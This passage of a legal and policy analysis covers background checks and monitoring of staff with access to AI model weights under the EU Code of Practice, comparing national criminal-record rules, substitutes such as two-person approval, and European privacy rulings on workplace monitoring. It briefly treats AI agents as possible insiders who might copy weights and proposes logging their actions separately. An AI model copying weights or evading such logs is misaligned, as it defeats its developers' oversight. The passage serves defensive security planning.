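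The refusal goes to the applicant, who can object and then go to court. The employer learns only that no certificate has arrived. It may infer that the certificate was refused, but it can't tell whether the conviction was for industrial espionage or hacking, and the applicant may simply have dropped out because she took another job.

Dutch law leaves employers some room to ask applicants directly about criminal records. The act that implements the GDPR allows an organisation to process criminal-offence data if it needs them to decide on a request by the person concerned, and a job application can count as one. But the Dutch data protection authority accepts screening only if the risks of the particular job make it necessary and no less intrusive method would do. The employer must also tell applicants in advance what the screening involves. Since a VOG lets an employer screen applicants without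 seeing the details of any criminal record, the employer would need a good reason to ask for more.

Keeping a copy is much less of a problem than in Germany or France, because the certificate contains no convictions.

Article 7:678 of the Dutch Civil Code gives two examples of deception in hiring that can justify immediate dismissal: showing forged references and deliberately giving false information about how a previous job ended. The second could well apply to an applicant who lies about having been dismissed for copying files. If the question was irrelevant to the job, the employer has a much weaker case, though Dutch law doesn't establish a right to lie as clearly as German law does.

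### Ireland: no official record

Ireland is important to AI developers because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have large offices in Dublin. Employers there can also find out the least from the state. The police run a vetting service under the National Vetting Bureau Acts 2012 to 2016, but it essentially covers work with children and vulnerable adults. A developer can't use it to vet an engineer, and the engineer can't apply for vetting herself.

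Section 4 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a criminal offence for an employer to require an applicant, employee or contractor to request their own data or to supply the result. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask the police for a copy of the data they hold about them, but an employer in Ireland may not require an applicant to do this and hand over the reply. The offence is justified because the reply could contain far more than a German certificate, possibly including old convictions and investigations that led nowhere.

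The remaining option is to ask the applicant. Section 55 of the same act allows criminal-offence data to be processed in several situations, including when the person explicitly consents or when it is necessary for steps they request before entering a contract. Consent is a poor basis in hiring, for the reasons given earlier. The pre-contract ground is more promising, but the employer still has to show that it needs the answer for this particular job, so a narrow question about theft, fraud, hacking and trade secrets is again the safest.

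Applicants don't have to reveal spent convictions, which the law treats as over for most purposes. Under the Criminal Justice (Spent Convictions and Certain Disclosures) Act 2016, many convictions with short sentences become spent after seven years. The act excludes sexual offences, and most people can have only one conviction treated as spent, apart from minor motoring and public order offences. The invented applicant's conviction is two years old, so she would have to answer truthfully if the developer lawfully asked about it.

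If she lied, the developer would probably find out only by accident, for example from a newspaper report. It could then dismiss her for misrepresentation. Irish employees are generally protected against unfair dismissal after a year, so from then on the developer would have to show that the lie was serious enough to justify dismissal and that it had followed a fair procedure. The developer may keep a signed declaration for as long as it needs one, but a ticked box saying "no relevant convictions" is enough.

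### Six more countries

This section also covers the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, because major AI laboratories have research staff in London and Zurich.

| Country | Who can obtain the record | Main limit on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The applicant orders a certificate | Article 8 of the Workers' Statute bans inquiries into opinions and into facts irrelevant to professional aptitude |
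| Spain | The applicant orders a certificate | The employer needs a statute that authorises the check, such as the one for work with children |
| Poland | The employer, for jobs in which a statute requires a clean record | The Labour Code lists what an employer may ask, and consent can't extend the list to convictions |
| Finland | The applicant, for listed purposes such as work with children | The employer may process only data directly necessary for the job, even with consent |
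| United Kingdom | The applicant, or an employer with the applicant's agreement, through a basic check | The basic check leaves out spent convictions; fuller checks are for listed jobs |
| Switzerland | The applicant orders a private extract | Article 328b of the Code of Obligations permits only data on suitability for the job or needed to perform the contract |

Italy's rule is the broadest in one respect, because it also covers existing employees and inquiries made through third parties, such as vetting firms. Breaking it is a criminal offence.

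In 2022, Spain's data protection authority fined Amazon Road Transport €2 million for requiring delivery drivers to supply certificates showing that they had no criminal record. The company had argued that it was protecting its customers and their parcels. An AI developer has a stronger reason to protect its model weights than a courier firm has to protect parcels, but it would also lack a law authorising the check.

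Such a law might look like Poland's 2018 act, which lets banks and other financial companies check certain applicants and employees for convictions. Poland has no equivalent for AI developers, so an AI company there may not run the same check on the person who manages access to its weights. In Finland, the state instead carries out security screening for some sensitive posts.

The British basic check is probably the easiest for an employer to use, but it isn't necessarily the most informative. In 2023, England and Wales shortened the periods after which convictions become spent. The hypothetical applicant's ten-month sentence would probably be spent already, in which case her check would come back blank.

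### The same job, different answers

The German certificate gives the employer the most detail, but the Dutch one is probably the better check. If the court had only fined the applicant for copying the files, her German certificate could have been blank, but Justis could still have considered the fine. Justis can do this because the employer never sees the record. A state that shows convictions to employers has to hide many of them to support rehabilitation, using crude criteria such as the length of the sentence. An official who knows the job can disregard a long sentence for dangerous driving and take a small fine for data theft seriously.

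The Dutch system has its own weaknesses. The four-year period is short for a job where the employer fears espionage, and the company has to trust a decision whose reasons it can't see. The company also learns little about engineers who recently arrived from countries whose records Justis doesn't receive.

In a company with a single access system, the label "cleared" can mean different things in different countries. For an engineer in Amsterdam, it can mean that an official examined her record, while for one in Dublin it can mean only that she made a declaration herself. A team in California that grants access to the weights may not know the difference. The system should therefore record the type of check and its date, for example "VOG, information profile" or "declaration only", but no result beyond the clearance.

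An employer in Ireland needs a basis in Irish law to use criminal record data, even if the data come from another country's certificate. People who live abroad can apply to the German registry, so a developer trying to even out its checks across countries could ask an Irish citizen in Dublin to order a German certificate with her Irish record attached. If Ireland supplied the data, the developer would still be getting round a restriction that the Irish parliament backed with criminal penalties, which would weaken its argument that the check was proportionate.

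The same limits apply when the developer vets people it already employs. Article L1222-2 of the French Labour Code sets a parallel rule for them, and a German or Dutch employer would again have to show that the question is necessary, for example because an employee has applied for direct access to the model weights. A company that questions its whole staff every year will find it much harder to show this.

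Legal limits on these checks probably reduce a developer's security only slightly in Dublin or Paris, though the effect is hard to measure. A conviction for stealing files is strong evidence against an applicant, but very few applicants have one, and an intelligence service would presumably send someone with a clean record.

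## Replacing a check the law forbids and explaining this to the AI Office

A signatory that can't obtain criminal records in Dublin still has to protect its weights from infiltrators there. Measure 6.2 of the Code lets it replace a measure listed in Appendix 4 with another that achieves the same mitigation objective. It has to explain the replacement in its Model Report, the document it uses to inform the AI Office about a model's risks and safeguards.

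### Whether a legal ban is a valid reason

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory deviate from the listed measures for any reason, including a legal ban, as long as it achieves the objective by other means. The clause mentions only the signatory's organisational context and digital infrastructure as reasons, but these are examples. Measure 7.3(3)(d) likewise requires the signatory to justify how the alternative achieves the objective, but not why it gave up the listed measure. A company that prefers not to run background checks could therefore deviate on the same terms as one that the law prevents from running them.

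A legal ban is still the better reason for omitting a check, because the AI Office could hardly fault a company for obeying Article 10 of the GDPR. However, the ban excuses only the missing check. The objective stays the same, because an infiltrator is as dangerous in a country that forbids the check as in one that allows it.

National law also rarely forbids every kind of background check. In Ireland, a developer can verify an applicant's identity, call former employers and ask a narrow question about convictions. Because the Code doesn't define "background checks", the developer could argue that these count and that it hasn't deviated from the Code, which is probably right on the wording alone. It would still be wise to explain how the checks differ between offices, because a reader at the AI Office who sees "background checks completed" may assume that they are the same everywhere. The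 Model Report already has to describe all security measures and how they meet the Security Goal, so the explanation adds only a few sentences.

The Code doesn't specify how well the alternative must work. Appendix 4.4(1) calls only for "protection" of the weights from insiders trying to gain access through work. Recital (f) refers to "equal or superior" outcomes, but in a passage about encouraging innovation. On a strict reading, the alternative must stop at least as many infiltrators as the check it replaces. Criminal-record checks catch few infiltrators, so their results are not hard to match.

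A measure that the Code already requires elsewhere shouldn't count as an alternative. Appendix 4.3 requires every signatory to use multi-factor authentication, review access every six months and limit non-hardened access, so a company that offered these in place of a background check would be counting the same protection twice.

### Substitutes a company can arrange itself

**Stronger identity checks** come closest to the objective, because they stop people who apply under a false name. After checking identity in person at hiring, the company can confirm it again when it grants access to the weights, which makes it harder for one person to pass the interview and another to do the job. Employers should also check CVs and references. The Dutch government's letter to parliament *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) reports research which found that Dutch universities and research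 institutes examined newcomers' identity documents at several points but paid less attention to their CVs and references. Even a perfect identity check misses a thief who applies under their own name, and a criminal-record check is supposed to catch such people.

**Staged access during probation** means that new engineers work through the restricted interface first and receive direct access later. This gives the company time to finish slow checks, and it would hinder an infiltrator who acts immediately, as KnowBe4's North Korean hire did. Employers can also usually end a contract more easily during the first months. But the EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions generally limits probation to six months, and an intelligence service that has placed someone in a laboratory can wait that long. Because a delay doesn't reveal who is honest, staged access alone doesn't meet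 the objective, though it makes the other measures more effective.

Requiring two people to approve any copying or export of the weights works without any knowledge of a person's past, because an infiltrator would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. The Code doesn't list this measure, so a signatory that introduces it is adding a new safeguard. It can meet the objective if it covers every way of getting the weights out, including emergency access. It must also cover the permission system itself, since an administrator who can create a second account can approve their own request. The second person has to understand the request and have time to refuse it, which is doubtful for an on-call engineer at three in the morning. The approver should come from another team, because close colleagues tend to trust each other.

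Requiring approval every time a researcher reads the weights would make some research impossible. For the 35 researchers with direct read access in the earlier example, the company could require approval only for copying the weights and for moving data out of the isolated environment. The company would then rely on its limits on outgoing data to catch slow theft.

**Giving no direct access to staff in countries where the law bars a check** fully meets the objective for those offices, provided that nobody there can regain access through a routine request. The rule should depend on where people work, not their nationality, to reduce the risk of a discrimination claim. It should also cover business trips, because otherwise an engineer from San Francisco could log in from Dublin.

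This is the most expensive substitute, and it is disproportionate if only a criminal record check is missing. A company whose main laboratory is in such a country can't use it at all. The remaining offices aren't necessarily safer either: Ding worked for Google in California, where employers have far more freedom to vet.

For the applicant in Dublin, it seems sufficient to check identity in person, take references, ask for a narrow declaration about convictions, and require two people to approve any copying of the weights. Someone with an undisclosed conviction could still get the job, but would need an accomplice to copy the weights.

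### Screening by the state

Government screening of a developer's staff is the best replacement for a forbidden check, because a government agency can consult police files and intelligence that no private employer may see. A company can't simply order this screening, so it is an option only where the state is willing to do it.

#### Germany

Germany's Security Clearance Act (*Sicherheitsüberprüfungsgesetz*) covers employees of private companies in two main situations. The first is access to classified information, which the state keeps secret in the public interest. A company can't classify its own trade secrets, so model weights qualify only if a public authority classifies them. A developer with a defence contract might obtain clearance for the engineers on that project, but not for everyone with access to its commercial models.

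The second is preventive protection against sabotage. It applies to sensitive posts in facilities that are vital to the population or important for defence, which the government designates by ordinance. It is meant for power supplies and dangerous industrial plants, where an insider could endanger many lives or disrupt public life. A developer would struggle to fit its training cluster into this category because stealing a model doesn't shut anything down, however dangerous the stolen copy might be.

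Under the reform in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Sicherheitsüberprüfungsgesetzes und zur Änderung beamtenrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), in force since 16 January, the screening of those who do qualify includes searches of public internet platforms and social networks, as far as necessary. People being screened must declare their social media usernames, contacts with foreign intelligence services and pending criminal investigations. After submitting the form, they must keep reporting certain changes, such as insolvency proceedings or a new investigation.

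A private employer could hardly justify asking an engineer for all of this, but the state can because a statute authorises it and adds safeguards. For example, a person has the right to respond to the relevant facts before the authority finds that they are a security risk.

The reform also tightened the rules for companies under sabotage protection. They must notify the authority, usually the economics ministry, of their sensitive posts within a year of qualifying. They may not put anyone in such a post until the authority has cleared that person. The maximum fine is €50,000 for failing to report the posts, compared with €10,000 for failing to remove an unscreened person.

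The act lets someone without clearance work in a post under sabotage protection for up to eight weeks if a screened colleague accompanies them constantly. It makes a similar exception for urgent work when no screened person is available. German lawmakers evidently regard supervision as an adequate replacement for vetting, but only for a short time. A developer that relies for years on approval by two people is going further than they did, so it needs to test the approval system regularly.

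Companies inside the system also complain about it. Bitkom's *Verteidigungsfähigkeit braucht praxistauglichen Geheimschutz* (2026) says that the procedures are often lengthy and hard to plan, and that newcomers to the defence market struggle to get in. VSW-Bundesverband, Germany's corporate security association, has asked for a "trustworthiness check" and more legal certainty for companies in *Strukturelle Weiterentwicklung des Geheim- und Sabotageschutzes* (2025), a lobby register entry that it updated in August 2026.

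#### France

France offers AI developers the most promising route. It protects sensitive research in restricted-access zones (*zones à régime restrictif*), which can be in private companies as well as universities. The zones are meant to stop people from acquiring knowledge that could be used to weaken the country's defence or security, or from diverting it to terrorism or weapons programmes. Anyone who wants to work in a zone, including doctoral students, interns and service providers, needs permission from the head of the organisation, who may grant it only if the responsible ministry gives a favourable opinion. Entering without permission is a criminal offence.

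This purpose fits a powerful AI model much better than German sabotage protection does. The company also receives an opinion rather than the person's record, as with the Dutch certificate of conduct, so it has less sensitive data to store. But a developer can't create a zone by itself. It has to persuade the ministry that its work deserves protection, and then allow direct access to the weights only from machines inside the zone, because letting a researcher log in from home would defeat the arrangement.

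#### The Netherlands

The Netherlands doesn't yet have a law of this kind for research. In April 2025, the government published for consultation a knowledge security bill that would have required researchers and master's students to pass a state screening before working with sensitive knowledge. The fields it named included AI (Security Management, *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*). The government expected to screen about 8,000 people a year (Pascoe, 2026, *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*).

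In June 2026 the education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament that the broad version was not feasible. The main problem was deciding whom to screen. Privacy law was not the obstacle, since the data protection authority's advice suggested that the bill had struck a good balance. But the bill didn't define the sensitive areas sharply enough, so institutions might have screened far more people than necessary. The inspectorate meant to supervise the system didn't know whether it could, partly because it was unsure what "access" meant. A signatory deciding who "might reasonably obtain" access to its weights has much the same difficulty.

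The coalition had wanted to screen only researchers from outside the EU, but the Dutch government concluded that this was legally untenable. That should discourage developers from doing the same without a statute that authorises it.

Letschert is now studying a narrower version, as the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) confirmed on 30 October. It would cover fewer technologies and perhaps leave out students, and she hopes to report on its feasibility in spring 2027, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). She is also considering whether to require institutions to run their own access policies instead of state screening.

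Even the original bill would not have helped an AI company, because it covered only universities and other knowledge institutions. Letschert wants comparable rules for business, partly because screening achieves little if a university vets its side of a joint project but the company doesn't. For now, a Dutch developer's other option is the existing law on positions of trust, under which the intelligence service screens people for posts where they could harm national security. A minister, not the employer, designates those posts.

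### EU laws that provide for background checks

EU laws on background checks in other sectors contain provisions that the Code lacks. Article 14 of the 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers organisations that provide essential services, such as electricity and drinking water. Section 10.2 of the annex to Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets cybersecurity rules for certain digital companies under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law.

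| | Appendix 4.4(1) of the Code | Article 14 of the directive | Section 10.2 of the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, through national law | Directly binding |
| Who decides on or runs the check | The signatory | National authorities, at the organisation's request | The company |
| Who is covered | People who have or might reasonably obtain access to the weights or the systems that manage access | Holders of sensitive roles, people with access to premises or control systems, and applicants for such posts | Roles that the company defines, where verification is necessary |
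| What the check includes | Not defined | At least identity and criminal records, for offences relevant to the post | Not defined |
| Limits | None stated | Proportionate, strictly necessary, and only to assess a security risk | As far as feasible, in line with applicable law and ethics, and in proportion to the risk |

Article 14 is close to the law an AI developer would need under Article 10 of the GDPR. It limits the check to relevant offences and a single purpose, and leaves the procedure to national law. Authorities can also obtain records from other member states through the EU's criminal records system, which a private employer can't do.

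The directive covers digital infrastructure but not AI model development. However, Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, along with banking and financial market infrastructure, from the chapter that contains Article 14, so a developer's cloud provider can't use Article 14 to vet the administrators who can reach the weights. The directive allows member states to adopt stricter national rules for these sectors.

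The regulation reaches further into the AI industry, covering providers of cloud computing, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, among others. Google and Microsoft both run cloud services and search engines, and Mistral announced a cloud service in 2025. A company that only builds models is not on the list, but it could still be covered if selling access to a model over the internet counts as cloud computing. NIS2 defines cloud computing broadly enough to make this arguable. In Germany, section 28 of the national act on the Federal Office for Information Security determines who is covered. The law firm SZA (2026) points out that this includes operators of critical facilities as well as the types of organisation listed in the act's annexes.

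Falling under the regulation would strengthen a developer's case for checking identity and work history, because Section 10.2 creates a legal duty to verify people's backgrounds. But the section doesn't mention criminal records or give safeguards for handling them, so it can't replace the national law that Article 10 requires. A cloud provider in Madrid therefore has the same difficulty checking convictions as an AI laboratory there.

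If the EU wanted signatories to check criminal records, the simplest solution would be to copy Article 14 into a law on advanced AI. The state would run the check, and the company would learn only what it needed to know. Without such a law, a signatory has to explain to the AI Office why its checks differ between offices.

### What goes into the Model Report

Under Measure 7.3(3), the security part of the Model Report has to contain four things:

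- the Security Goal, including the types of insider that the company aims to stop
- all the security measures it has implemented
- how these measures meet the goal, and how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's report
- for each deviation from a listed measure, a justification of how the alternative achieves the objective

The signatory gives the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the signatory generally has to update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the signatory will place a more capable one on the market in less than a month. The signatory can describe a new substitute for a background check in the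 next update.

The signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. By contrast, Measure 9.2 on serious incidents allows redactions to comply with other Union law, which would include the GDPR. The signatory therefore can't plan on redacting employees' details from the Model Report later and has to write the security part without personal data from the start. Leaving out names isn't always enough. For example, "our access administrator in Zurich failed the check" identifies someone if Zurich has only one administrator. The signatory should combine small groups into a larger total and leave out the results of individual checks.

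A useful justification starts with what the forbidden check would have revealed, then shows how the alternative deals with the same danger. One sentence on the legal ban is enough. Evidence that the alternative works, such as a test of the approval system, also helps, as does admitting what the alternative can't stop.

Here is a possible entry for the invented developer with 115 people on its access list, assuming that some of them work in Dublin:

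> **Appendix 4.4(1), background checks.** We verify the identity, right to work and recent employment of everyone who can obtain direct access to unreleased weights (115 people). Where national law permits, we also check for convictions relevant to the post. In Ireland we cannot obtain official records, so applicants sign a declaration limited to theft, fraud, computer offences and misuse of trade secrets. To achieve the same objective, new staff in Dublin use only the restricted interface for six months. After that, two people from other teams must approve any request they make to copy or export weights. These controls would not stop a group of insiders working together. External testers tried to bypass the approval system in September 2026 and failed. We will repeat the test in March 2027.

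The company should keep the results of the external test and the legal advice behind the statement about Ireland. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office. The Office had already asked developers about Article 55 in August 2026. This requirement doesn't justify keeping individual vetting files. The Code's ten-year retention period applies to documents such as descriptions of the model and its evaluations, so it isn't a reason to store employees' declarations for ten years.

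The entry also has to match the Safety and Security Framework, the broader document that sets out how the company manages risk. If the framework promises criminal-record checks for everyone with access to the weights, the Dublin office will breach it from the first day. Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess regularly whether it has followed its framework, including any failures and the reasons for them. It is easier to promise "checks appropriate to the role and permitted by local law" and describe the differences in the Model Report.

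The AI Office may still find the alternative too weak. The company would then have to strengthen it, for example by requiring approval for more kinds of access or moving the most sensitive work elsewhere. The AI Office can't solve the problem by ordering a check that national law forbids.

### What developers have published about vetting

A developer will find little to copy in its competitors' public documents. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House they would limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it and set up programmes to detect insider threats. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, these four companies, Mistral and eleven others made a shorter pledge that also included safeguards against insiders. Neither pledge mentioned background checks.

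The companies' own documents from the following period describe access controls in more detail than they describe vetting:

- **Anthropic** announced in May 2025 that access to the weights of its most capable models required authorisation by two people, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. But its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that this level of security had to stop. These included employees who already had access to systems that process the weights, and they are the people whom Appendix 4.4(1) of the Code covers.
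- **OpenAI** wrote in June 2024 that staff needed approval from more than one person to reach the storage that holds model weights.
- **Microsoft**'s framework of February 2025 aimed to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. It restricted access to the most capable models' weights to core research, safety and security teams.
- **Google DeepMind**'s framework of September 2025 tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels, so readers have to consult RAND's report to learn what these might mean for staff.
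- **Mistral**'s pledge in Seoul gave no details of how the company would protect its weights from insiders.

None of these passages explains what a background check covers, how often the company repeats it, or what replaces it where the law forbids it. They are also statements of policy, which don't prove what a company does, and developers often revise such documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' public documents with the Code's third draft. The final Code sets higher expectations for signatories, so the older documents are a poor guide to what the AI Office should accept now.

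The Code won't necessarily make vetting practices public. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their security if published. Withholding some details makes sense, because a spy could use a list of offices with lighter checks to decide where to apply. But a company could safely publish which groups it vets and what kinds of check it uses. Under the GDPR, it has to give applicants in Europe much of this information anyway.

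## Monitoring staff who have access to the weights

Developers need to detect copying of the weights even by staff they have vetted, because employees can turn against the company after it hires them. Logs of who opened which file can expose these employees, but they also show what honest employees do throughout the workday, so European courts and regulators restrict such logging.

### What the Code makes a developer collect

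Most of the data about staff comes from the Code's alerts for copying to unmanaged devices and from its detection software, whose alerts a security team reads. Unmanaged devices are presumably those the company doesn't control, such as a private laptop. To raise a copying alert, the system has to record which account opened the file and where the copy went.

EDR software typically records which programs someone starts, which files they open and which servers their machine contacts. Its main purpose is to find intruders and malware, but the record also shows when an employee began work and how long they spent on a news site.

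The Code leaves developers some choice, since Samwald and colleagues write "and/or" between EDR and intrusion detection systems, which can watch network traffic instead of activity on each machine. A developer could install EDR on the machines that can reach the weights and use network detection for the accountants. The developer would then learn less about the accountants, but security would be weaker, because outside attackers often enter through an ordinary office laptop.

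Appendix 4 does not require signatories to read messages, record keystrokes, take screenshots or score employees' behaviour, and it does not specify how long to keep the logs. A company has to justify any such monitoring, and how long it keeps the logs, on grounds other than the Code.

### Monitoring the file or monitoring the person

A company can log all access to the weights, or it can monitor everything an employee does. An access log contains entries such as "account 41 read 3 gigabytes from this file at 14:20". Monitoring an employee produces messages, keystrokes, screen images and behaviour scores, most of which have nothing to do with the weights.

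The first method works unusually well for weights, because they are a few very large files in places the company has already listed in its registry. A thief can rename, encrypt or split a one-terabyte model, but even a copy compressed to a tenth of that size is 100 gigabytes, which is hard to move unnoticed. Text is much easier to disguise. According to the US indictment, Linwei Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A developer worried about research secrets will therefore be more tempted to watch people closely, but the Code's copying alerts cover only weights.

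The access log is personal data because it links actions to named employees. If a manager uses it to see who works late, the company is monitoring staff for a purpose it never announced. The log's rules should therefore limit its use to protecting the weights and deny line managers access to it.

AI agents need accounts separate from those of the researchers who use them. The Code counts models among possible insiders. Privacy law doesn't protect an agent, so the developer can record everything it does with the weights. If the agent works under a researcher's account, its actions are logged as the researcher's, and it is hard to tell which of them copied a file. Either way, the instructions the researcher types to the agent are the researcher's personal data.

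### The Bărbulescu factors

The leading European judgment on monitoring employees comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. It covers 46 states, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, so its rulings also matter for laboratories in London and Zurich.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights (2017) found by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect the private life and correspondence of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer dismissed after his employer recorded his messages. He had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at the company's request to answer customers, and the company banned private use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included conversations with his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. The Romanian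 courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages, or what reason it had for reading them. The Court added that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

The judgment lists six factors, which the Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* summarises. In slightly fuller form, they are:

1. whether the employer clearly told the employee about the monitoring in advance
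2. how extensive and intrusive it was, including how long it lasted, how many people saw the results, and whether it covered only the flow of communications or also their content
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads content
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked
5. what happened to the employee and how the employer used the results
6. whether safeguards protected the employee, especially against someone reading content without prior notice

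The Convention binds states, so an engineer can't sue a developer in Strasbourg. National courts must still apply the factors, which overlap heavily with the GDPR's legitimate-interests test. Chatzinikolaou (2017), in *Bărbulescu v Romania and workplace privacy*, cautioned that how much reassurance employees can take from the ruling depends on its grounds. Those grounds are largely procedural. The Court did not ban employers from reading messages, and an employer with a strong reason, clear notice and good safeguards may still be able to do so.

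### Three designs compared

Here is how the factors apply to three systems that a developer might consider for the 115 people on its access list.

| Factor | Access log for the weights | Scanning of outgoing files | Behaviour-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Simple to explain | Must say which channels it covers and when a person opens a file | Hard to give if nobody can explain why a score rose |
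| Extent | Actions on the weights only | Anything leaving the machine, including private files | Most of the working day |
| Reason | Directly tied to theft | Strong for very large files, weak for ordinary documents | Unusual conduct may have nothing to do with theft |
| Milder method | None that still shows who copied the file | Check size before content | Access log and export limits |
| Consequences | A question about a specific copy | A blocked transfer, then a question | Suspicion without a specific accusation |
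| Safeguards | Few readers, no use for appraisals | Two people approve before anyone opens a file | Can't undo the breadth of the collection |

The access log should be lawful in most countries if the company tells staff about it and follows national procedure, which in Germany includes getting the works council's consent.

How much the scanning of outgoing files intrudes on employees' privacy depends on the settings. Software that opens every attachment and upload will eventually open a letter from a doctor or a complaint to a trade union. The developer can avoid most of this by checking the size of each transfer first. Few employees have a private reason to send 20 gigabytes out of a research cluster, so the system can block such a transfer without opening it and prompt the sender for an explanation. The system should run only on machines that can access the weights. It also needs a limit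 on the total sent from each account, because a thief could get around a limit on single transfers by sending the weights in many small pieces.

Some companies also decrypt employees' web traffic so that the scanner can read it. This exposes their private activity on banking and medical sites, and it does little to help detect very large transfers, because encryption barely changes a file's size.

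The behaviour-scoring tool is the hardest to justify. Such software builds a profile of each person's normal behaviour and raises their score when they depart from it, for example by logging in at night or visiting job sites. New parents and people looking for another job would score highly, and so might an employee who prints documents for a whistleblowing report. The company would collect far more data than it needs and learn mainly that someone's life had changed, which Britain's security advisers warn is weak evidence.

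A much narrower tool could be lawful, such as one that only compares how much data each account reads from the weights store with how much similar accounts read. Such a tool adds only simple calculations to an access log. The legal problem comes more from the data used to calculate the score than from the score itself.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically suspending an employee would have such an effect, but suspending an account for an hour until someone checks the alert probably would not.

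### Covert monitoring and keyloggers

Security teams sometimes want to monitor in secret, because a thief who knows about a log may try to avoid it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted secret monitoring in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), but on narrow facts. A supermarket manager had found that stock and sales didn't match, with losses of more than €20,000 in one month. The company installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones at the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. It dismissed 14 people after ten days of footage.

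By 14 votes to 3, the Court found no violation of the employees' right to private life. The company had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the losses were large, and several employees seemed to be acting together. The tills were open to the public, and few people saw the footage before the company told the staff about it. The Court added that the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough. Under this standard, a developer with large unexplained transfers from its weights store might be able to justify a few days of covert monitoring, but fear of espionage alone would not justify it.

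National authorities can be stricter about the details. The CNIL fined the Paris department store Samaritaine €100,000 over hidden cameras that also recorded employees' conversations. According to datenschutz notizen's *CNIL fines Samaritaine €100,000 for hidden cameras*, the regulator considered the sound recording unnecessary for preventing theft. The store had not carried out an impact assessment or consulted its data protection officer. The CNIL allows hidden cameras only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances, and if the employer has analysed and can justify their use.

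Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on keystroke logging in July 2017 (2 AZR 681/16). An employer had told its staff that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems. It then installed software on a web developer's computer that recorded every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. The employer dismissed him after he admitted to some private work, including programming a computer game.

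The court held that the keylogger violated his right to control information about himself, because the employer had no suspicion, based on specific facts, that he had committed a crime or another serious breach of duty. It therefore refused to consider the records as evidence. His not objecting to the announcement did not amount to consent. The judgment predates the GDPR, but a court would probably decide the same way today. A keylogger captures passwords, deleted sentences and private messages, and it shows less about the theft of a weights file than the log on the server that stores the file.

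Employees have a right to know that the developer logs access to the weights, why, for how long and who reads the log. These rules don't oblige the developer to disclose its alarm settings, such as a 20-gigabyte threshold.

### What regulators have fined

On 19 December 2024 the CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company had used monitoring software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025). Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025) reports that the software counted employees working from home as inactive when they didn't type or move the mouse for 3 to 15 minutes. Enforcement Tracker adds that it regularly took screenshots. Two cameras also filmed the office continuously, with sound, including a break area.

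The software did not measure whether employees were working, because someone on the telephone or in a meeting works without touching the keyboard. The CNIL also found that the company had failed to inform employees properly, secure the data adequately or carry out an impact assessment. It took the company's small size into account when setting the €40,000 fine, so the amount is a poor guide to what a large AI developer might face.

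Amazon's case shows that French judges allow some measures of inactivity. The CNIL fined its French logistics company €32 million in December 2023 over the scanners that warehouse workers carry. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports. The court accepted three indicators, including one that registered a scanner as idle only after more than ten minutes without use during certain tasks. Another flagged items that a worker had shelved less than 1.25 seconds apart, a possible sign of error.

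The judges accepted these indicators because each had a narrow trigger and an operational purpose, as does an alert on copying weights. But the judges upheld the complaint about storage, because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days. A developer therefore can't set one retention period for all its monitoring data and defend it as generally useful.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Lombardy region €50,000 in its *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025). The region had kept employees' e-mail metadata, such as senders, recipients, times and subject lines, for 90 days and their web browsing logs for 365 days. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees' email metadata privacy breach* (2025) breaks the fine down into €20,000 for the metadata, €25,000 for the browsing logs and €5,000 for old requests for technical support.

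Lombardy had made a real effort to protect its staff. Three suppliers each held a different part of the browsing data, so none of them could link a website to a name without the others. The region said that no alarm in the previous year had required it to put the parts together. The Garante gave it credit for this but pointed out that the region could still identify anyone by asking all three. It ordered the region to:

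- cut the storage of browsing logs to 90 days, after which it could keep them only in anonymous form
- make records of failed attempts to open blocked websites anonymous
- investigate an alarm at the level of a department first, and look at an individual computer only if that failed
- encrypt the names of the people assigned to each computer, and limit access to a few specially chosen staff

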